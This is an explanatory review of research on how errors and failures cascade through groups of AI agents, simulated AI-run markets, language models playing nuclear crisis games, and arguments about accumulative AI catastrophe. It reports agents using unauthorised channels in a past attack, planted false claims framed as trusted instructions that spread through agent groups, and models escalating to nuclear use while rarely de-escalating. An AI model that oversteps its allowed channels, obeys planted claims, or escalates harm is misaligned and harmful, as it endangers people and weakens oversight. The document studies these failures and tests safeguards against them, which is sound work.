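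Accuracy and the error score both fell in the three-agent chains, with accuracy going from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues think this happened because later agents removed true details as well as false ones. A single agent that could look up documents was more accurate than the chain, at 0.80 in one of the paper's comparisons and 0.82 in another, but its error score was higher, at 0.33 and 0.35. An organisation that wants complete answers might therefore do better to give one agent good sources than to add two more agents.

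#### Whether position or model explains the fall

The published averages imply that in the main experiment GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek second and LLaMA third. For example, the average score for LLaMA's answers is identical to the third agents' average. The error score might therefore have fallen because LLaMA writes better-supported answers, even if it corrected nothing.

An additional test of all six orders helps separate the two explanations. GPT-5.3 had an average score of 0.418 when it went first in the main experiment, and about 0.33 when it went last in the additional test. If the two sets of runs are comparable, going last explains about 0.09 of the total fall of 0.15, and the choice of the last model explains the rest. Passing an answer along a chain seems to reduce unsupported claims, but by less than the main result suggests.

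The scores also depend on how the researchers calculated them. Leaving out one part of the scoring method at a time raised the final score from 0.272 to between 0.301 and 0.338, even though the experiment was designed so that the agents never see their scores. A change in the score measured with one method is therefore more informative than the score's level.

The paper also describes tests with deliberately inserted errors and with chains of five and seven agents, but gives no results for them. The tests with inserted errors would have allowed the most direct comparison with Xie and colleagues, and the longer chains would have shown whether errors keep shrinking.

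### Predicting a system's response from its agents

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions with and without a planted error and compared what each agent read and wrote in the two runs. Their main tests used six workflows, three Qwen models, and questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

In some runs, the researchers altered a fact in material that went to all the agents, and in others they altered it in only one agent's input. Average accuracy across the six workflows fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents received the error, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one did.

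In these workflows, an error in a shared source did far more damage than the same kind of error in one agent's input. If only one agent reads a wrong date, the others still have the original, but if every agent reads it, none has a correct copy to compare it with. This resembles the difference between a common-cause failure and a trigger that has to cascade to do much harm.

The workflow mattered even when all the agents received the error. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with feedback between agents. The largest model still lost 21 to 33 percentage points, though it was the most accurate before the researchers added errors and so had more correct answers to lose.

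#### How the prediction works

Yu and colleagues estimate how much of a change in each agent's input appears in its output. They then multiply these amounts along each route through the workflow and add up the products from all the routes.

Suppose an error changes the first agent's input by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and half of this change appears in its output. The second agent's input then changes by 0.4. If a quarter of that appears in its output, the final answer changes by 0.1. If another route adds 0.05, the total change is 0.15. The actual method tracks four kinds of error at once, including factual mistakes and irrelevant material, and allows one kind to lead to another. It also works for one-way chains, because it follows the workflow from start to finish and doesn't test whether an error could circulate forever.

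The researchers tested the method on new questions. Its predicted ranking of how strongly systems would respond had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured ranking for the three models, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best method that ignored the agents in between reached only 0.36 to 0.58.

The method predicted the size of the response much less successfully. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely better than the best simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. It could therefore help a developer choose the less vulnerable of two workflows, but not estimate how much damage an error would do.

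These predictions rely on changes measured by a language model. The model had received some information about the planted errors, which may have influenced its scores even though it was told not to use that information as evidence. On a benchmark covering ten subjects, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 depending on the subject.

### Why the results differ

| | Xie and colleagues | Jamshidi and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
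|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Planted false notice | Models' own mistakes | Planted changes to facts |
| Where it starts | First agent's instructions | First agent's answer | Shared material or one agent's input |
| Chance to check it | Probably little | Often good, from general knowledge | Good if other agents have the original |
| Network | Chains, stars and meshes of 3 or 4 agents | Chains of 2 or 3 agents | Six workflows |
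| What the researchers counted | Agents that repeated or relied on the claim | How well answers were supported | Correct final answers |
| Main result | All agents adopted the claim in five of six frameworks | Error score fell by about a third in three-agent chains | Large losses from shared errors, small losses from errors in one input |

Xie and colleagues ran a separate set of tests that provide the best evidence on how a source's authority affects the spread of errors. They put a false claim into an ordinary message and checked whether it reached the final output. On its own, the claim rarely did, except in one combination of framework and task, where it reached the output in 47% of runs. When the claim appeared to come from a trusted source, it reached the final output in at least 85% of runs on every task in five of the six frameworks. In the sixth, the rate was between 32% and 52%.

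Since the frameworks and tasks were the same, apparent authority seems to explain most of this difference. It probably also helps explain the result of the main experiment, where the false notice was part of the first agent's own instructions. Developers want agents to follow instructions, so an agent that accepts such a notice is behaving much as they intended. That result is a serious warning about errors in instructions, but it is weaker evidence about errors that agents make while working.

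Some facts are easier for agents to check than others. Jamshidi and colleagues used subjects that textbooks and encyclopedias cover, and the average error score ranged from 0.27 for photosynthesis to 0.49 for black holes. A language model can often recognise a false statement about photosynthesis from its training, but it can't use its training to check whether a company moved its data last week. Many of the facts that agents pass on at work are of this second kind, such as which version of a file is current or whether a test succeeded. The experiments with chains of textbook answers probably understate how easily errors in these facts spread.

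The researchers also counted different things. If four agents all repeat a false claim that doesn't affect their answer, that would count as complete spread in one experiment and as no damage in another. Yu and colleagues counted only damage to final answers, so the small losses they found from single-agent errors don't show that the errors stayed with one agent.

It is harder to say how much stronger models would help, because only Yu and colleagues ran the same workflows with weaker and stronger models. They used the newer GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 only to check their scoring, not as agents.

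One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers could plant two false claims in the same workflow, one that the agents can check and one that they can't, and place each claim in an agent's instructions in some runs and in an ordinary message in others. Recording both how many agents repeated each claim and whether the final answer was wrong would show how much each difference matters.

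### Safeguards tested on agent groups

Xie and colleagues also built a safeguard that checks the messages agents send each other. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, it sends the message back to the agent that wrote it for rewriting. The safeguard removes the contradictory claim if the agent keeps repeating it.

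Claims that are new to the record are harder to handle. In its fast mode, the safeguard labels them as uncertain and passes them on. In its balanced mode, it checks those from influential agents, such as a manager. In its strict mode, it checks them all, using a knowledge base and a language model.

The researchers tested three frameworks and compared the safeguard with simpler methods. The table gives the average results. The cost of running a model depends largely on how many tokens, or short pieces of text, it reads and writes.

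| Method | Runs without the false claim in the final result | Runs with a usable result free of the claim | Tokens per such result | Seconds per such result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own work | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Safeguard, fast mode | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Safeguard, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Safeguard, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |
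| Guard that accepts or rejects whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Guard that controls which agent acts next | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |

The safeguard's fast mode kept the claim out of the final result in an average of at least 89% of runs, the paper's headline figure. The averages include bare claims, which seldom spread even without the safeguard. In the worst combination of framework and test, fast mode succeeded in only 58% of runs. Strict mode raised the average by five percentage points but used 2.7 times as many tokens.

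The guards in the last two rows usually kept the false claim out of the result, but mostly because they left the group with no usable result. A company that measured only contaminated results would think these guards worked fairly well.

The safeguard also needed the power to block messages. When it could detect false claims but not block them, it kept the claim out of the final result in only 3% of runs, compared with 2% for a group with no safeguard, and it used almost five times as many tokens as that group.

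#### Slower spread is still spread

In the AutoGen mesh, the fast mode reduced the estimate of β from 0.26 to 0.05, and the share of agents that had adopted the claim by the end fell from 76% to 17%. But the estimate of δ also fell, from 0.10 to zero. Since 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 is greater than zero, the growth condition still holds. If the model were exactly right, adoption would at first double about every five rounds, instead of about every one and a third, and would eventually reach every agent.

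The safeguard succeeded in these tests because the tasks ended before the claim had spread far. The estimate of zero may be unreliable, since little adoption was left to measure. But if it is roughly right, agents that work together for weeks would need to find and remove old errors as well as filter out new ones.

The safeguard also depends on the quality of its sources. Xie and colleagues built the knowledge base themselves for tasks they had selected. Agents that write new software or investigate an outage would often make claims that no knowledge base covers.

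#### Choosing where to help

Yu and colleagues used their measurements to decide which agent most needed help. In one test, they disabled some agents in workflows that used the 14-billion-parameter model, and accuracy fell from 0.32 to 0.17. Restoring the single agent that their method selected raised accuracy to 0.31, which was higher than when they restored a random agent, the last agent or the agent whose output had changed most.

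In another test, the researchers gave one selected agent documents relevant to each question. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens. Giving the documents to every agent used many more tokens and was clearly more accurate only for the 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers planted no errors in this test, so its results apply to ordinary work and don't show that giving documents to one agent would stop a false claim elsewhere in the group.

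### What small groups cannot show

In a group of four, a claim that starts with one agent can reach only three others, so a cascade that would have stopped at ten agents in a larger group looks the same as one that would have reached ten thousand. Experiments this small can show that errors pass easily between agents, but they can't show how cascade sizes are distributed, including whether the distribution has a heavy tail.

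Small numbers of runs can also miss rare cascades. Xie and colleagues ran each network shape 20 times in the codeword tests. If something never happens in 20 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Even the 250 three-agent chains could miss an outcome that occurs once in 100 chains. Large cascades can be even rarer than that, as in Watts's 1,000 trials, which produced only one.

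In all three experiments, the researchers laid out the workflows in advance. Agents in large deployments may choose which agents to contact, or use unauthorised channels as they did in the Hugging Face attack. An analyst who calculates ρ from the intended design could therefore get a figure that is far too low.

Researchers also can't use planted errors to measure how many errors agents make in a day. They can measure only how far each error spreads, and a company needs to know both. The experiments also measured only what agents wrote, but an agent that can send payments or delete files may do harm before any other agent repeats its mistake.

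Any extrapolation of the adoption model to larger groups of agents would be uncertain. If 1,000 agents all read one another's messages, ρ is 999. With δ = 0.10, a claim would gain adopters at first if β were just above 0.0001, so almost any error would spread. But an agent with 999 sources might give each one little attention, and the estimates of β were already lower in the five-agent mesh than in the chain. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would need to run the same test with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents and measure β at each size.

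## Simulated markets and military crises with AI decision-makers

AI agents can react to one another's actions without exchanging messages. If one agent sells shares and the price falls, others may sell too. If one country's AI adviser recommends putting missiles on alert, the other country's adviser may respond by recommending the same. Researchers have studied both kinds of reaction in simulations.

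### Why automated investors may sell together

US share prices fell by more than a fifth on 19 October 1987. Kohli (2026) writes in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* that investors at the time had $60–90 billion of shares managed by formulas that sold as prices fell, and sees the same danger in portfolios run by AI agents.

Agents built on the same AI model may read a news story the same way and try to sell the same shares. Agents built on different models may also sell together if they follow the same risk rules. One such rule, the volatility target, cuts a client's holdings when prices swing more than usual, halving them if the swings double.

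Suppose agents hold 5% of the market and half of them follow this rule. When the swings double, they try to sell 1.25% of all shares. If investors normally trade the market's whole value once a year, these sell orders equal about three days of normal trading.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Having many AI companies protects a market only if their models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models are both wrong, they would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose at random. Real models agree much more often, and two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Models from the same developer agree somewhat more than others. More accurate models also agree more on their wrong answers, so models' mistakes may become less varied as models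 improve.

A majority vote among models removes errors that only a few of them make, but not errors that most of them share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

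These agreement rates leave out how often models fail on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for both by measuring the share of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one of them is wrong.

Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent and they pick among three wrong options at random, the measure is about 2%. If both are wrong on 6% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 87% of those, it is 37%. In the second case, a bank that used one model to check the other would get far less protection than the two error rates suggest.

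Unlike exam questions, investment decisions usually don't have fixed answers, but Kohli cites research by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which two leading models' readings of market sentiment had a correlation of 0.78. In the same research, language models expected recent returns to continue about three times as strongly as human forecasters did. Agents that extrapolate this way would tend to expect further losses after a fall.

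### A simulated market of AI-run portfolios

Kohli simulated a market of 20 large US shares, using blocks of real daily returns from 1990 to 2022. Each client has an agent that forms opinions about the shares, adjusts the portfolio, applies risk rules and trades. Half the agents follow a volatility target, and 30% follow a rule that halves a client's holdings after a 15% loss. The agents' trades move prices, but twice as much selling pushes prices down only about 41% further.

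#### How many independent investors there are

Kohli first calculated how much variety the agents' opinions contain. In September 2026 one provider accounted for 80.5% of chatbot use worldwide. Two randomly chosen users would therefore have about a 66% chance of relying on the same provider. Kohli assumed that 40% of the variation in agents' opinions comes from clients' own circumstances and 60% from the AI models. Of the models' part, 48% is common to all providers, an estimate based on work by Ross and colleagues (2026). The average correlation between two agents' opinions is then

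0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49.

With a very large number of clients, the average opinion would vary about as much as the average opinion of two independent investors (1/0.49 ≈ 2). Splitting the clients among any number of equal providers would raise the equivalent number of independent investors to at most 3.5, because the opinions of models from different providers would still be correlated.

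#### What made the market fragile

In the simulation, greater concentration among providers made almost no difference to how often the market crashed, even though the market had so little variety. An agent that likes one share usually buys it with money from selling another, so common opinions change the prices of individual shares without moving much money out of the market. Risk rules, by contrast, make agents sell everything at once.

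The number of agents mattered much more. Kohli measured how far their trades pushed the market down over five-day periods. In the worst 1% of periods, the fall was more than 0.6% when agents held 1% of the market, 1.4% when they held 5%, and 2.2% when they held 15%. Agents that checked risk every day and traded at once caused falls about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by older automated advisers that had the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month. Yearly volatility rose only from 19.5% without agents to 19.7% when they held 15% of the market, so a regulator who watched only volatility would have missed the problem.

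Concentration did matter when one provider's model was wrong about the market as a whole. Kohli made one provider's agents falsely pessimistic for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When every provider made the same error, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of the number of providers.

The selling seems to have fed on itself only slightly. If each 1% fall makes agents sell enough to push prices down by another κ%, the first fall grows by a factor of 1/(1 − κ), which is the formula for average cascade size with r replaced by κ. Even when Kohli made every agent follow risk rules and let prices fall in proportion to selling, the estimated κ reached only 0.06, which adds about 6% to the first fall. Most of the damage seems to come from many agents reacting to the same rise in volatility, which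 is closer to a common-cause failure than to a cascade. However, the estimate covers only reactions to the previous day's price change and could miss slower feedback.

#### Which safeguards worked

The table shows how each safeguard changed the size of the rare five-day falls when agents held 5% of the market.

| Safeguard | Change in the size of rare falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | 0% |
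| Advice that depends more on each client's circumstances | +3% to +6% |
| Strong random noise in each agent's opinions | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Capping the agents' total daily trading under stress | −35% |
| Giving clients different settings for their risk rules | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

Variety worked when Kohli applied it to the risk rules, because they were the common cause. Using different AI models did not change those rules. A tighter cap on trading reduced the falls by 59%, but it restricted agents on more than half of all days. When combined with the other two measures, the cap restricted them on only 0.7% of days, because those measures had already spread out the selling.

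The best remedy also depended on the trading rule. When all agents used volatility targets, giving them different settings reduced the falls by 65%, because they would otherwise respond to the same signal in the same way. Varying the settings had no clear effect when agents used rules that sell after a loss. Under those rules, clients with different portfolios already reach their loss limits at different times but then sell in large blocks, so slower selling helped more.

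Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents holding 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of about 40%, by a further 8.6 percentage points. They made the 2008 low slightly shallower because they sold early and began buying again before prices reached the bottom. The simulation adds the agents' selling to prices that already reflect the automated selling of the time, so these figures are illustrations more than estimates.

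The combined safeguards reduced rare falls by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative assumptions. But in all 14, the agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and no investors step in to buy when agents push prices too low. Kohli, an independent researcher, also had to choose how many agents use each risk rule, because there is almost no data on real AI-run portfolios. The simulation shows that shared rules can be more dangerous than shared models, but not how many real agents share those rules.

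Kohli cites reports that identify concentration and correlated behaviour as risks, including the Bank of England's April 2025 report on AI in finance and a 2024 report by the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. In 240 simulated economies with randomly chosen settings, concentration among AI providers did not help predict the size of later market falls. A measure based on the agents' total trading, the market's volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation in their size. Regulators would need trading data from many firms to calculate this measure, but Kohli shows that firms could supply totals without revealing any client's trades.

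### Whether language models herd more than people

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in a type of laboratory market where human traders often produce bubbles and crashes. The models kept prices near the asset's true value and produced only weak bubbles. This is good evidence that AI traders can be steadier than people, but the experiment used an asset whose true value was known. The models' strategies also varied less than people's, so if an asset's value were uncertain, more of them might make the same mistake at once.

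*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulated stock traders that could switch between trading styles and saw how many others used each one. The researchers told some agents to follow the crowd. Only one of four models, Qwen, then switched to the majority's style on significantly weaker evidence (p = 0.04). With four models tested at the usual 5% level, there is about a 19% chance that at least one would pass even if the instruction affected none of them. The result for Qwen is therefore weak, and the results for the other three mainly show that telling an agent to herd may not make it do so.

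*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) suggests the opposite. Its agents made recommendations after seeing what other agents recommended. The researchers measured how far this shifted the agents' choices from those they made independently, and compared the result with the shift among people in an earlier experiment who saw how often others had downloaded songs. The agents' shift was about nine times as large as the people's when the social influence was weak and four times as large when it was strong. The tasks differed, so these ratios are only a rough guide. Models trained to reason step by step shifted much less than other models.

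These results may differ because agents could work out more for themselves in some experiments than in others. A trader who can calculate an asset's value has a reason to ignore the crowd, but someone choosing between songs has little information beyond what others chose. Real investors are often somewhere in between. In the experiments on planted errors, agents also seemed to resist false claims better when they could check them.

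Records of real trading could show which result applies outside the laboratory. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) notes that public contests such as Alpha Arena, which gave six models $10,000 each to trade, publish profits and losses but not the steps behind each decision. The paper tracks two groups of trading agents over six months, from users' instructions to the resulting trades, and covers herding and cascade sizes.

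### The reciprocal fear of attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how two sides can frighten each other into a war that neither wants. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears the other will, and each knows the other has the same fear. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack and applied it to nuclear-armed states.

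An invented example shows how the fear can grow. Suppose each of two countries has a 5% chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and becomes 0.6 percentage points more likely to strike first for every point of danger it sees from the other. The initial 5% danger adds 3 points to each country's chance of attacking, raising it to 8%. Each country then sees 3 points more danger, which adds another 1.8 points and raises the chance to 9.8%. The next round raises it to 10.9%, and it eventually settles at 5%/(1 − 0.6) = 12.5%.

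If each point of danger added 0.9 points instead of 0.6, the chance of an attack would settle at 50%. If it added 1 point or more, the chance would keep rising until someone attacked. With the response at 0.6, a false alarm that doubled the initial 5% would double the final chance from 12.5% to 25%. Raising the response to 0.8 without a false alarm would have the same effect.

The response is stronger when striking first brings a large advantage or leaders have only minutes to decide. It is weaker when a country could still retaliate after an attack, because its leaders can wait. AI could strengthen or weaken the response. Faster analysis might give officers more time to check a warning, as they did during the nuclear false alarms of 1980, but if two opposing systems both acted within seconds, nobody would have time to check.

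### Crisis games played by language models

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented countries that could negotiate, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated early on. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare. Those models are now several generations old.

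#### Payne's tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Their actions did not have to match their announcements.

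Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets rather than whole cities, were used in 95% of games. He counts any action with a score of 450 or more as use, but two of those actions, scored 850 and 950, are only threats or preparations to attack cities. He also says such threats came before any nuclear use on three occasions. If these were three separate games in which no use followed, the share of games with actual use would still be 81%.

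All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, and the game's accident rule raised it to all-out war. This rule gave each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of going further than the player intended, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

The models rarely de-escalated. After one model took a nuclear-level action, including threats, its opponent reduced its own level of force only 25% of the time. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions or withdrawing in any of the 21 games. The outcome also depended heavily on which models were playing, as three games with the same scenario show.

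| Players | Highest action | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | Threat to attack cities (850) | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | Nuclear attack on a military base (575) | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 and a copy of itself | Announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration (125) | 40 |

The scenario was the same each time, so it can't explain the difference. But each pair played only one game, and luck may explain part of it. Two copies of the same model were not always peaceful. In another scenario, a game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

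#### Deadlines and rewards

Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and 12 ended after a stated 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 crossed Payne's threshold for nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. It won none of the games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. Claude's typical highest action in a game was about the same with or without a deadline, so deadlines did not affect every model in this way.

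Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may become aggressive in another, and that safety tests should therefore vary the time pressure. The games support this, but they don't show that the deadline itself caused the change, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories. In one, both players were told that the side that hesitated would be annihilated and that success required decisive nuclear action. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Running each story with and without a deadline would separate them.

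The scoring also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The high rate of nuclear use shows that these models would pursue a winning strategy even if it involved using nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if a nuclear strike made both sides lose.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests another reason for the escalation. Published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on appearing willing, while officials express doubts in private. A model trained on public texts would learn the threats and miss many of the doubts. This explanation is plausible, but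 nobody has tested it by changing a model's training data and repeating the games.

#### Comparisons with people and with other tests

Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have escalated less under the same rules. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the models' decisions depended strongly on how the researchers described the scenario.

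The closest study to a follow-up had calmer results, though it did not repeat Payne's games. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about 380,000 questions on nuclear policy, about half of them based on crises. In each crisis, the models had to recommend one of five actions, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening it in 8% to 22%.

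GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap. Part of it arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the highest rate for any model in the benchmark, about 45% of games would include nuclear use. Differences in setup probably explain the rest of the gap. Payne's models faced an opponent that reacted, a score that rewarded force and, in many games, a deadline, while Jensen and colleagues' models answered a single question with nothing to win.

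The answers also depended on details of the question. When North Korea was the country seeking advice, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers, compared with 10% for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a possible nuclear strike increased the rate by up to eight percentage points, but had no significant effect on most models. Because the rate varies with the details of the question, a single percentage can't describe how a model behaves in a crisis.

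### From simulated crises to real ones

Every game in Payne's tournament began with a crisis already under way and an AI model in charge. The real risk also depends on how often such crises occur, how often leaders follow a model's advice, and how people on both sides respond. Playing 21,000 games instead of 21 would give a more precise rate under the tournament's rules, but it wouldn't measure any of these factors. Kohli's simulated crashes have the same limit, since their frequency depends on how many agents the researcher puts in the market and which rules those agents follow.

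One game, like a single accident, can still show that something is possible. For example, a game showed that GPT-5.2 can approach all-out nuclear war in a simulation. Simulations are also more reliable for comparing conditions, such as two risk rules, than for predicting how often disasters will happen.

No state is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of that decision, according to Jensen and colleagues. Models could still influence the decision, because armed forces already use AI to analyse intelligence and support decision-making. A leader with only minutes to decide may have little chance to question the options a model has drawn up.

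Asking a model the same question several times would expose some unreliable advice. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in a different order each time. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some answers but not in others. Consistent advice is not necessarily safer, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on the crisis questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

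## Arguments and expert judgement about AI catastrophe through cascades

Nobody has seen AI set off a cascade that threatened civilisation, so the evidence about such an event consists of arguments, invented scenarios and expert opinion. Unlike outage records for power lines, these cannot show how often the event would happen. But researchers can break a scenario into steps and check which steps have support from real events.

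### Decisive and accumulative risk

An existential catastrophe would kill everyone or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI might cause one. On the decisive path, a single abrupt event causes the catastrophe, usually the act of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources and eliminates the people who might switch it off. On the accumulative path, many smaller disruptions weaken society over years, until one more disruption causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

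Both paths involve cascades. The paperclip-maker gains control of computers first, then of economic networks and infrastructure. It would overwhelm even a healthy society, so the damage depends mostly on the trigger. On the accumulative path, the damage depends mostly on the state of society, because the same shock would have done limited harm some years earlier.

Kasirzadeh draws the distinction partly because researchers who study existential risk and those who study social harms, such as misinformation and surveillance, usually work separately. If social harms can add up to an existential one, there may be nobody studying how they combine.

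### Testing the accumulative case

Her example takes place in 2040. AI-generated fakes are so common that people can no longer agree on basic facts. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power and communications networks. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and close government surveillance has reduced people's trust in their governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Distrust hampers efforts to restore order, AI systems in health care and communications fail, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

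Damage accumulates only if it occurs faster than people repair it. Suppose AI does 10 points of damage a year to a country's institutions, and collapse becomes possible at 50 points. If the country repairs half the outstanding damage each year, the total never exceeds 20. If it repairs only a tenth, the total passes 50 in the seventh year. The case for accumulative catastrophe therefore requires evidence about repair as well as harms, but Kasirzadeh's scenario mostly lists harms.

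The weaknesses must also make one another worse. A communications failure can do this by slowing emergency repairs, which then prolongs the failure. But harms can also offset each other. People who have learned to distrust what they see online may be harder to fool with the next fake video, and a wave of fraud may lead banks to check payments more carefully. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how different feedback loops interact. She calls for computer simulations and for checking models of these loops against historical data and controlled experiments.

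The next step is the weakest part of her example. She argues that once society is fragile enough, a modest shock could bring it down. But the shock in her scenario is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents that leaves billions of people without electricity. That would be a disaster in any society, so the scenario doesn't show that a small trigger would be enough.

Finance offers a better illustration. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides on the global financial system, Danielsson (2026) describes a "double coincidence" in which a cyberattack hits markets already under stress. On a calm day, the attack is a costly incident for the firms it hits. The same attack could have worsened a crisis on 1 October 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, or on 16 March 2020, as the pandemic set off a rush for cash. Banks would have hoarded money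 because they were unsure whether payments would arrive, and trades would have failed to settle.

If markets are under severe stress on one day in 50, an attack on a random day has a 2% chance of falling on one of those days. An attacker who waits for such a day can make this almost certain. This matters for the accumulative case because its triggers may not be random, since someone who wants to do harm has a reason to strike when society is weakest.

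The last step in the scenario is that the collapse must be permanent. Kasirzadeh describes recovery as extremely challenging and irreversible collapse as a real possibility, but she doesn't say what would prevent the survivors from rebuilding.

The accumulative hypothesis makes a prediction that researchers could test before any collapse. If society is losing its ability to recover, recovery from similar shocks should take longer over time, much as a system near a tipping point returns to balance more slowly. Researchers could compare how long hospitals needed to restore normal care after cyberattacks of similar size in 2020, 2025 and 2030. Slower recovery would support the hypothesis, at least for hospitals, and faster recovery would count against it. Kasirzadeh's own proposal for governing such risks would help collect this kind of data. She wants separate bodies to monitor each sector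 and share their findings, much as financial regulators track risks across many banks.

### Earlier work on global systemic risk

Other researchers had made similar arguments without giving AI a special role. *Synchronous Failure* (Homer-Dixon et al., 2015) describes how several stresses can combine within one system, how crises in separate systems can then merge, and how the result can spread around the world. It uses the financial, energy and food crises of 2008 and 2009 as examples. These crises are good evidence that trouble in one market can spread to others across the world, but the world economy recovered, so they are poor evidence for permanent collapse.

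Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) argued in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* that research on existential risk paid too much attention to dramatic hazards and too little to the vulnerabilities that make a hazard deadly. Manheim (2020) went further, arguing in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that growing complexity and interdependence could make civilisation fragile even if nobody ever invented a technology capable of destroying it. In *Systemic Contributions to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025) tried to connect two separate bodies of research, one on how risks arise within the global system and the other on the worst possible outcomes.

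Kasirzadeh adds to the older work by identifying AI as a source of many weaknesses at once. But the older work suggests that much of the weakness an AI-related shock acts on may come from elsewhere, such as debt, war or disease. It also suggests that measures to reduce vulnerability, such as food stocks or power grids that can restart without outside help, are useful whatever the next trigger is. A government can therefore justify some of them without settling how dangerous AI is.

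### The case for resilience

Most faults do not become disasters. About five in six of the power-line cascades described earlier stopped at the first stage, and engineers ended the large outages of November 2026 within about a day. People who doubt the accumulative case think society as a whole also tends to stop faults early or recover from them.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations must change their procedures before they can make much use of a new technology, and those in safety-critical fields do so cautiously. This gives people time to notice problems and build defences. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour policies that help society withstand many kinds of harm, rather than attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands.

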